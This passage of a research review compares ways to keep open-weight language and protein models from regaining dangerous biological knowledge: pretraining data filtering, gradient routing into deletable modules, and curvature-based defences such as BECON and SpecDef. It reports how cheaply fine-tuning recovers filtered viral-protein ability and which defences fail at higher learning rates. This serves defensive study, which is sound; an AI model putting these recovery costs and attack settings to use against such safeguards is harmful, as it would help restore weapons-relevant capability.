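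The number is so large partly because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, doubling the loss would count as a 1,024-fold slowdown. The number also seems to involve some extrapolation. The largest unfiltered model probably used roughly a thousand times as much computation as the smallest, so a model with a 7,000th of the largest model's computation would be smaller than any in the series.

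More importantly, the slowdown measures how little the model knows, not how hard it is to teach. Rathi and Radford tested how hard it is to teach separately, by fine-tuning the filtered models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. They did the same with a model that had unlearned medicine through RMU, the method that redirects activations. At 1.8 billion weights, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU. Loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many.

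The RMU model began with about three times the loss of the model trained with token removal, so it seemed to have less of the knowledge. But its loss fell sharply within a couple of steps, while the filtered models improved gradually.

Rathi and Radford also checked whether filtering knowledge out of the training data makes a model harder to control, as some earlier work on toxic text had suggested. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a token-filtered model only has to detect that some words are unfamiliar. But the model was also worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer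 couldn't easily allow one and forbid the other.

### Models of proteins

Maiwald and colleagues, many of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared recovery costs in dollars across model sizes, which neither of these studies did. They used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from words. The models are trained to fill in amino acids that have been masked out. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and someone could use that ability to help design a dangerous virus.

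The team trained 23 models of a widely used design, ESM-2, each on about 315 billion tokens. The models had from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The narrowest filter removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent of the data. The widest removed all viral proteins and other proteins that closely resemble them, 4.8 percent of the data.

Removing all viral proteins from the training data reduced larger models' accuracy on those proteins more than smaller models'. Maiwald and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between each model's ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

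However, most of the loss was in the retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered model predicted best. For the family that includes influenza, the largest model's correlation fell by only 0.018 on average across nine sets of measurements. Averages over all viruses can therefore make a filter look more protective than it is for a particular pathogen.

The team measured recovery by fine-tuning the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training data until the models predicted masked amino acids as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows results for the widest filter on the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover at 650 million weights. The costs assume $4 an hour for an H100 chip running at 34 percent of its peak speed.

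| Weights | Operations to recover (× 10¹⁸) | Share of training tokens | Cost of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | under 0.04 | under 0.05% | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.08–0.13% | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.29–0.33% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

The figures are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning. The ability to make predictions about mutations returned sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations in the largest model.

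The recovery appears to be genuine. When the team trained the recovered model and the unfiltered one further on laboratory measurements, their correlations for viral proteins ended within 0.001 of each other. Even training on measurements of non-viral proteins alone closed 63 percent of the filtered model's original gap to the unfiltered one, though the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' language models gained no knowledge of the dangerous subject from unrelated Wikipedia text. Proteins from different organisms have much more in common than a Wikipedia article and a virology paper, so protein models may regain more of the filtered knowledge from other data.

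Unlike O'Brien and colleagues' attack, this one didn't need experts to select the data, because most viral sequences are public and already labelled by species. Maiwald and colleagues therefore left the cost of finding the data out of their estimate.

### Filters already in use

Some developers of biological models use data filtering as their main safeguard. Evo 2's developers trained the open-weight model on DNA but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the protein model's training data. This made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but barely worse for other proteins.

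Harmful knowledge may persist in Evo 2's hidden layers, and common techniques can recover it, according to Scale AI, which took part in the research described in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson). The model never trained on the excluded genomes, so any such knowledge presumably came from related sequences that the filter left in, such as those of viruses that infect bacteria.

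Maiwald and colleagues cite another experiment in which fine-tuning Evo 2 on the viral genomes left out of its training data improved some of its dangerous abilities. They note that without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much of the lost ability came back. They designed their own study to include such a comparison, though with a different kind of model.

Most specialised biological models lack even this protection. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, only 1.4 percent of notable biological models other than large language models have any safeguards, compared with 95 percent of leading language models.

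### Disagreements about scale

In both Rathi and Radford's experiments and the protein experiments, filtering left a bigger gap in larger models. To close that gap, an attacker has to repeat some share of the original training. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, that share fell as the models grew, though it fell faster for RMU than for filtering. But in the protein models, it generally rose with size.

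Part of this disagreement may come from how much data the two teams used in the original training. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data, roughly in proportion to their size. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Suppose a model with ten times as many weights needs three times as many tokens to recover. If its original training also used ten times as many tokens, recovery tokens as a share of original tokens fall to 30 percent of the previous value. If the original training used the same number, the share triples. The attacker needs the same number of tokens in both cases. The two teams also studied different kinds of model and data, so this may not explain the whole difference.

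The total cost matters more to an attacker than the share, and it clearly rose in the protein models. Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but a rough calculation suggests that size alone won't make it one. If a model with 300 billion weights needed as many tokens as their 3-billion-weight model, recovery would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. With ten times as many tokens, it would cost $50,000 to $80,000. That would deter a lone amateur but not a well-funded group, and developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

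The experiments also disagree about how much better document filtering is than changing a finished model. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage, while Rathi and Radford found a 1.5-fold one. The two teams studied different subjects, used different filters, compared filtering with different methods and measured success differently. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models questions about hazardous biology, while Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical papers. A model may learn a subject's style and vocabulary before it can answer questions about it. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only one size of model, so their results don't show how the advantage changes with size. According to a theoretical argument from October 2026, filtering's advantage also depends on how a model's weights are represented.

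### The trouble with labels

Filtering depends on correctly identifying the text to remove. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's experiments with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of detecting such text, including word lists, language models with written instructions and a small model fine-tuned on examples. They had no labelled documents, so they tested most of these methods on documents that a language model had written for the purpose.

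Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written instructions worked best on this test, but it was too expensive to run over all the training data. Chen and colleagues used the small fine-tuned model for their main filter because it did almost as well. They also tried a two-step filter that combined both. Surprisingly, a new model trained on data from this combined filter did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this happened because real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones used to compare the methods.

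The small model alone worked better. It lowered the newly trained model's accuracy on WMDP from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, without a significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. But even the unfiltered model knew little, so this result is weak evidence about more capable models. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy, and left that question for future work.

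Rathi and Radford measured the effect of bad labels by flipping some of them at random. When the labels were fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious. Large enough models can still learn the permitted subjects from what remains, but in these experiments aggressive filtering made the models worse at everything.

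Filtering also works better when it starts early. When Rathi and Radford left the filter off for the first 40 percent of training, it became about ten times less effective, so adding a filter only in the last stage of pretraining would lose most of the benefit. They suggest that developers could train a filtered model and later teach a separate copy the missing subject for approved users, which would cost much less than training a new model. Developers could also produce both versions by confining the knowledge to removable parts of the network.

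### Information supplied later

Filtering limits what a model learns in training but not what it can read afterwards, so O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt contained the answer. For the test, a language model wrote a question about each of 1,000 abstracts of papers on the dangerous subject. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand.

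Circuit breaking made up for this weakness, because it disrupts the processing of dangerous text wherever the text comes from. A filtered model with circuit breaking failed to use the abstracts. But when the attackers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, none of the combinations of defences stopped them.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model gives limited help in such cases, because a person who can search for the passage can also read it. This argument is weaker for a project that requires finding and combining dozens of papers than for a single fact, because an AI agent with a search tool could do that work much faster than a novice. Maiwald and colleagues expect a similar problem with protein models that look up related sequences while they run.

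This weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of restricted material for trusted researchers and leaving the database out for other customers. If the weights are open, any user can connect the model to such a database.

### Facts, habits and skills

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that insulting someone or trying to comply takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text. But a detail about a particular virus appears in only a few documents, and a model that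 has never seen them can't easily guess it.

Many dangerous abilities fall between these cases. Working out why an experiment failed requires both facts about the organism and general laboratory reasoning, which a model can learn from harmless biology. The multiple-choice questions in most of these studies mainly test the facts. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that their classifier detects medical knowledge, although some text could improve medical ability without containing any. A filter broad enough to catch such text would remove much of what makes a model useful to doctors and biologists.

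Larger models may need less text to learn a subject, and no filter catches everything. The benefit of filtering grew with model size in Rathi and Radford's experiments, but they warn that it could shrink in models able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a few found with a search tool. No language model of published size in the filtering experiments had more than 7 billion weights, so this remains untested. Rathi and Radford think filtering would still help, because a model without ready knowledge has to reason at length about a dangerous task, which gives monitoring software more to detect. That mainly helps companies that run their models on their own computers.

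## Can a capability be confined to parts that are deleted before release?

Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data leaves a model that is poor at that subject for everyone, including vaccine researchers. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the text but letting it change only a marked part of the network, so that what the model learns from it is stored there. The developer can later delete that part, and what remains should resemble a model that never trained on the subject.

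In small experiments, the better versions of this method have worked about as well as filtering when the labels were accurate, and better than filtering when many labels were missing. The largest model tested has 5 billion weights.

### One training step

In Cloud and colleagues' procedure for language models, the developer adds extra units to some layers and trains the whole network from random weights, limiting how much the original units in those layers can change in response to words from the domain to be forgotten. The developer then deletes the extra units. A little more training on ordinary text repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

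Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced a stricter version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which marks some of the network's existing units instead of adding new ones. A network with six weights is enough to show its rules. It has one input, $x$, and three hidden units. Unit $i$ multiplies the input by a weight $a_i$ and passes the result to the output through a weight $b_i$, so the output is

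$$y = a_1 b_1 x + a_2 b_2 x + a_3 b_3 x.$$

The developer marks $a_3$ and $b_3$ for biology. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, where $t$ is the correct output, and $x$ is 1. The gradient is then $(y-t)\,b_i$ for each $a_i$ and $(y-t)\,a_i$ for each $b_i$. What happens next depends on the label:

- For text labelled as biology, the whole network computes the output, but the training program sets the gradients of the four ordinary weights to zero before it updates anything.
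- For text labelled as harmless, the program temporarily sets the marked weights to zero, so the ordinary weights have to manage without them. This also makes the gradients of the marked weights zero.
- For unlabelled text, training is normal and can change all six weights.

The table shows one step of each kind from the same starting point, with a learning rate of 0.1. The correct output is 2.2 for the biology and unlabelled examples and 2.0 for the harmless one, so the network's output is 1 too low in every case.

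| Weight | Start | After biology | After harmless text | After unlabelled text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| $b_1$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $a_2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $b_2$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| $a_3$ (marked) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| $b_3$ (marked) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

If the developer deletes the marked pair after the biology step, the output is 1.0, the same as the ordinary weights produced before that step. After the unlabelled step, the ordinary weights produce 1.26. If the unlabelled example was about biology, some of what the network learned from it remains after the deletion.

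### Why unlabelled text may end up in the marked part

That leak should shrink as training goes on. Suppose labelled examples have raised the marked pair's contribution from 0.2 to 1.1. The output on an unlabelled biology example is now 2.1, only 0.1 too low, so the ordinary weights change a tenth as much as they did in the table. A filtered network has no marked pair, so if the filter misses the same example, the output is 1.2 too low and the ordinary weights change twelve times as much as in the routed network.

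Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Once the marked units have learned a subject, they also reduce errors on related unlabelled text, so the other units have little to learn from it.

Some of their evidence comes from deliberately narrow labels. In one model, they forced the word "California" to train only a single number among the activations of the middle layers. Words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number, although the restriction didn't apply to them. In a model with 700 million weights, they routed just 20 words and word fragments related to virology. Deleting the marked units damaged the model's predictions on all kinds of text, so they briefly retrained it on ordinary text and then on two virology papers. Compared with before the deletion, its loss was still 0.18 higher on virology text but only 0.03 higher on ordinary text.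 The virology increase was almost the same when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the marked units had learned more than those words.

One experiment tested the effect of missing labels on a small model trained on children's stories. The forget domain was the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. Whenever some of the labels were missing, routing raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did, even after fine-tuning on 64 forest stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to fine-tuning. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

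Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the ordinary weights. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain, and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After deletion, their largest model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. The leakage was therefore

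$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Leakage stayed at or below 2 percent when up to 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Filtering has 100 percent leakage by definition, because a model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. Leakage was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

The mechanism is less clear than it appears from these figures. Shilov and colleagues measured the gradients from unlabelled text and found that Spanish mainly affected the marked weights, as expected from absorption. But its gradients in the ordinary weights were nearly as large as those from English. They suspect that the gradients' direction matters as well as their size.

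### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They marked 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer for biology, along with one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words. They labeled the articles with Wikipedia's topic classifier. Each article got only one topic, so some biology remained in articles about medicine or chemistry.

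The researchers compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each model's "compute penalty", the share of training computation that an ordinary model could skip and still match it. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

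| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after deletion | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Narrow filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Broad filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

SGTM removed more biology knowledge than the broad filter and kept more knowledge of related sciences. The model trained with the narrow filter did better on everything the developer would want to keep, partly because other text had replaced the biology articles in its training data. So SGTM is worth using over the narrow filter only if the small amount of extra biology knowledge it removes matters.

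Cloud and colleagues' original version did much worse on this task, ending up roughly where the model with the narrow filter had been after 20 percent of its training. The original blocks the error signal at the activations, which also distorts the updates to weights that are supposed to learn. SGTM lets the signal through and discards only the unwanted updates.

Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until they predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 50 steps after unlearning with RMU, 325 with the narrow filter, and 350 with either the broad filter or SGTM. Those 350 steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much biology as the Wikipedia dataset contained.

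SGTM was resistant partly because it was a slightly weaker model overall. When it was compared with filtered models whose training had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge, it took about as long to recover its biology knowledge as the narrowly filtered model. Its biology also improved faster at first, so it may have lost some of that knowledge only superficially.

### Several subjects and larger models

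*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest tests. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on a restricted subject always trains that subject's module but only sometimes trains the shared weights (half the time in the main experiments). Ordinary text sometimes passes through a randomly chosen module, so that the model works with or without the modules.

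Roland and colleagues express performance as a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means a model predicts a given kind of text as well as an ordinary model did after 60 percent of its training. The table shows results for a small model trained on children's stories, with four restricted topics, including alien encounters. They compared GRAM with filtering, with adapters trained on top of a filtered model, and with an unlearning method called MaxEnt.

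| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM was close to filtering on every measure, while fine-tuning undid nearly all of the unlearning. The ratios for removed topics are high even with filtering, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other children's story.

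A more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each made up 0.25% of the training data. GRAM and the adapters again performed about as well as filtering. Fine-tuning again reversed most of the unlearning.

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, keeping only virology. As the models grew, the compute ratio for the removed subjects fell, and GRAM stayed close to filtering. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms than the smaller ones, but they had fallen further behind an ordinary model of the same size.

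The larger models also seemed to resist fine-tuning better, but this result is weak. Every attack used about 500,000 tokens per subject, equal to about 22 percent of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data but only 0.2 percent in the largest model's. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the capability, as with filtering. They also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.

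GRAM's advantage was clearest when half of the labels were removed. In a model with 400 million weights, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering or adapters. The ratio for general text was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering.

This comparison puts filtering at a disadvantage because the filter kept every unlabelled document. A developer could instead discard anything suspicious, which Rathi and Radford found can make up for poor labels. The labels were also missing at random, but a real classifier is likely to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly. A module that has never trained on labelled examples of those kinds may not absorb the unlabelled ones. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

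### Two models from one training run

Routing lets a developer keep the full model for vetted users and give everyone else a version without the restricted parts. Four modules allow sixteen combinations from one training run, while filtering would need a separate run for each. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four modules at once, the model predicted virology as well as it did with the virology module alone, although training had never combined the modules.

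A developer can instead train one filtered model and then train a separate adapter on each restricted subject, using about the same total computation as GRAM. With accurate labels, this worked about as well as GRAM on the realistic subjects. Its main weakness was that performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once.

Making the full model good also conflicts with thoroughly limiting the other one. In Shilov and colleagues' main Wikipedia experiment, the full model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85 percent, because so few weights could learn from the labelled articles. When they marked more units and let biology text train some of the shared weights, the full model's penalty fell to 30 percent, but the limited model's penalty on biology also fell, to 88 percent, below the 95 percent that the narrow filter achieved.

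Roland and colleagues saw the same conflict in their story models when they varied how often restricted text could change the shared weights. When it never could, the ratio was 0.88 for kept topics and 0.69 for removed topics. When it always could, the ratios were 1.04 and 0.89, and fine-tuning raised the ratio for removed topics to 0.97, so the removal had almost no effect.

The developer also has to choose the restricted subjects before pretraining. If a danger becomes apparent later, no module will contain the relevant capability, and the developer must retrain the model or fall back on unlearning. Preparing more modules in advance helps only with dangers that somebody has thought of. It is also not known whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. As of July 2026, Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, had not used it in its production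 models.

Theft is a bigger problem with routing or adapters than with filtering alone. Someone who steals a filtered model still has to teach it the missing subject. With routing, the developer also holds the full version, and a thief who copies that gets the subject too. In the 800-million-weight model, each module was only about 6 percent of the size of the ordinary network, so a developer could store the modules separately under tighter security. But the computers that serve vetted users would still need both parts.

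For an open-weight release, the developer has to delete the modules from the published files, because users could turn them back on if they were only switched off in software. Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could still supply the missing information in the prompt, as with filtered models.

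## Can a model be proved hard to retrain?

An experiment on tamper resistance can only show that particular attacks failed. A proof could also cover attacks that nobody has tried, which would be valuable for open weights because a developer can't repair a defence after release. Nobody has yet proved that a real language model is hard to retrain, and most of the theory so far concerns the limits of such defences. Neither steep curvature nor missing information guarantees slow recovery, though both seem like good reasons to expect it.

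### Recovery time

A proof needs an exact definition of "hard". Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, count the updates that an attacker makes before the loss on the target data falls to a chosen threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \min\{t : \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}.$$

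Here $\theta$ denotes the released weights and $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ updates. The attack $\mathcal{A}$ includes which weights to train, the optimiser, the rule for the learning rate and the data sampling method. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over the attack's random choices. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite.

An attacker will use whatever works best, so resistance to a family of attacks $\mathfrak{A}$ is the recovery time of the fastest one:

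$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \min_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}).$$

The recovery time against a family of attacks is the number of updates the fastest attack needs, so if three attacks take 40, 600 and 9,000 updates, the recovery time is 40. Adding an attack to the family can shorten the recovery time but never lengthen it. A certificate is a number that a developer can calculate from the released model, with a proof that the recovery time is at least that many updates.

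This definition leaves out the computation each update takes and any work the attacker does before the first one. *DETER* (2026), a paper on suppressing a subject during pretraining, instead measures the computation an attacker needs to reach the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) sets a broader goal: the model's score on the target subject must stay below a threshold after every attack within a budget and in every question format tested, and the defence may reduce ordinary ability by no more than a fixed amount.

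### Why steep curvature slows training

Curvature measures how fast the gradient changes as a weight changes. Take a single weight $w$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hw$, so a training step with learning rate $\eta$ turns $w$ into $(1-\eta h)w$. With $h = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, each step halves $w$. With $h = 100$ and the same learning rate, each step multiplies $w$ by $-49$, so the loss keeps growing. Training converges only if $\eta$ is below $2/h$, so higher curvature requires a lower learning rate.

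A real model has many weights, and its loss curves more steeply in some directions than in others. A table called the Hessian holds all the curvatures. If one learning rate serves every direction, it has to be small enough for the steepest, which makes progress slow in the shallowest. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$ be the largest and smallest curvatures. Their ratio, $\kappa = \sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, is the condition number. For a bowl-shaped loss that curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$ satisfies

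$$\|\theta_t-\theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\|\theta_0-\theta^*\|^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the bottom of the bowl. When $\kappa$ is 10, 44 steps are enough to cut the squared distance to the bottom by 99 percent. When $\kappa$ is 10,000, the formula guarantees the same cut only after about 46,000 steps.

### The smallest example

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their product. The output is 1, and an attacker wants it to be 2, so the attacker's loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-2)^2$. The curvature of this loss is $b^2$ in the direction of $a$ and $a^2$ in the direction of $b$. At $(1, 1)$, both curvatures are 1. If the developer releases $(100, 0.01)$ instead, the output is still 1, so users notice no difference, but the curvature in the direction of $b$ is 10,000.

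With a learning rate of 0.25, one step from $(1, 1)$ raises the output to 1.56. The same step from $(100, 0.01)$ raises it to 2,501, and training breaks down. The attacker now needs a learning rate below about 0.0002.

However, at a learning rate of 0.0001 the first step takes the output almost exactly to 2, because $b$ only has to move from 0.01 to 0.02. Steep curvature slows this attack only when other weights have to share the tiny learning rate. Suppose the attacker must also move a third weight, $c$, from 0 to 1, with a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)^2$. Starting from $(1, 1)$ with a learning rate of 0.25, $c$ gets within 0.01 of its target in 17 steps. Starting from $(100, 0.01)$ with a learning rate of 0.0001, it takes about 46,000.

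The attacker can remove this delay without any training by dividing $a$ by 100 and multiplying $b$ by 100. This returns the model to $(1, 1)$, and the attack takes 17 steps again. Giving $a$ a learning rate 10,000 times larger and $b$ one 10,000 times smaller also removes the delay.

### Slowing one task and not another

A developer would like to slow down harmful training without slowing down everyone else's. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, worked out when this is possible for a simple linear model. A fixed layer $\theta$ turns inputs into features, and the attacker uses gradient descent to train a linear classifier on those features. They call the model immunised if it meets three conditions:

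- The condition number for the harmful task is much larger than it would be if the attacker trained on the raw inputs.
- The condition number for the ordinary task is no larger than it would be on the raw inputs.
- The model still does about as well on the ordinary task.

In this setting the Hessian is $\theta^{\top}K\theta$, where $K$ describes how much the inputs vary in each direction. Suppose $K$ is diagonal, with entries 4 and 1 for harmful inputs and 1 and 4 for ordinary ones, so both condition numbers are 4. If $\theta$ doubles the first feature, it multiplies the first entry of each Hessian by 4. The harmful task's entries become 16 and 1, which raises its condition number to 16 and slows training. The ordinary task's entries both become 4, which lowers its condition number to 1 and speeds up training.

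This works only because the two kinds of input vary in different ways. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the main directions of variation in the two kinds of input line up exactly, no choice of $\theta$ can make one condition number as large as possible and the other as small as possible. By analogy, slowing down training on a subject unlike everything else may be much easier than slowing down training on dangerous virology without also slowing it on ordinary biology.

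The result also assumes that the attacker uses gradient descent. A standard formula gives the exact solution to a linear problem of this kind, so an attacker could find it without taking any gradient steps.

### An upper bound where a lower bound is needed

The curvature formula gives a number of steps that is enough for an attacker to succeed, but it doesn't prove that fewer steps would fail. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about earlier work on immunisation. A large condition number is necessary for slow training but doesn't guarantee it, as the jump from 1 to 2 in a single step illustrates.

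The loss that remains after a given number of training steps has a lower bound that depends on the size of the gradients as well as on curvature. One step on a bowl-shaped loss can't lower it by more than the learning rate times the squared size of the gradient, so small gradients limit progress. A defender should therefore also look for a plateau, a region where the harmful loss hardly changes as the weights move.

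Their method, BECON, trains for both properties. In one test, a fifth of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful. After fine-tuning, a model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9 percent of malicious prompts. Increasing the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1 percent, promoting a plateau alone to 10.4 percent, and doing both to 3.7 percent.

The lower bound doesn't guarantee that a real model will be hard to retrain. It assumes a bowl-shaped loss and exact gradients computed from all the data at once. It also depends on the gradients at every point along the attack, which the developer can't know at release. The loss may be flat around the released weights but not a short distance away. When the attacker had the weights of a Llama-2-7B model protected by BECON and trained it only on harmful examples, the model gave harmful answers to 1 percent of malicious prompts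 after 5 passes through the data, 27 percent after 20 and 50 percent after 50. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it".

### SpecDef

The most developed theory of resistance to fine-tuning, presented by Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, is also based on curvature. They considered three ways to lengthen an attack and settled on increasing curvature after ruling out the other two. One was to trap the model at a poor local optimum, as Henderson and colleagues hoped to do. But such traps seem to be rare in deep networks and are computationally hard to find, and an attacker can escape them by adding noise to training. The other was to start far from any weights that would do the harmful task well, but pretrained models are usually close to good solutions for many tasks.

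Their defence, SpecDef, applies the $(100, 0.01)$ trick to whole layers. A layer's table of weights stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Rosati and colleagues proved that the steepest curvature of the loss has a lower bound, and that this bound rises with the largest singular value of a suitable layer. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few layers by a huge number, then inserts layers that shrink the result by the same factor, so the outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Changing ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b this way takes less than 15 seconds.

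With a large enough multiplier, training fails at any learning rate, because it either diverges or produces updates too small to have an effect. Rosati and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned biology through ELM. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt at relearning diverged, usually within about 10 steps, and the WMDP-Bio score stayed near 20 percent. Scores on general tests changed by at most about one point, even with much larger multipliers. Three optimisers that account for curvature also failed once the multiplier was large enough.

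A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples at the lowest learning rate, the ordinary model took 293 steps on average to pass 60 percent on their measure of harmfulness. The model with a multiplier of 1,000 took 33, although it was badly damaged in at least one of the three runs. Common optimisers adjust their step sizes automatically, so larger gradients can speed up training until it becomes unstable.

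SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning, because it steepens the loss for every kind of data. A hospital that wanted to adapt the model to its own records would have the same trouble as an attacker.

### Ten earlier defences at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences, using five learning rates and three runs at each. The table gives the average number of steps before the model passed 60 percent on WMDP-Bio. "Over 510" means the model was still below 60 percent when the run ended.

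| Defence | WMDP-Bio before attack (%) | Steps at lowest learning rate | Steps at highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama-3.1-8B) | 48.2 | 93 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 20 |
| Circuit breaking | 25.1 | 300 | 23 |
| RMU | 25.9 | over 510 | 23 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 33.7 | over 510 | 30 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | over 510 | 33 |
| NPO | 28.2 | over 510 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | over 510 | 50 |
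| NPO with SAM | 27.5 | over 510 | 63 |
| TAR | 29.0 | over 510 | 66 |
| Data filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | 40.8 | not reported | 126 |

Someone who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that seven of these defences worked. TAR looked best, scoring only 30.7 percent after 510 steps. At the highest rate, all ten failed within 126 steps on average.

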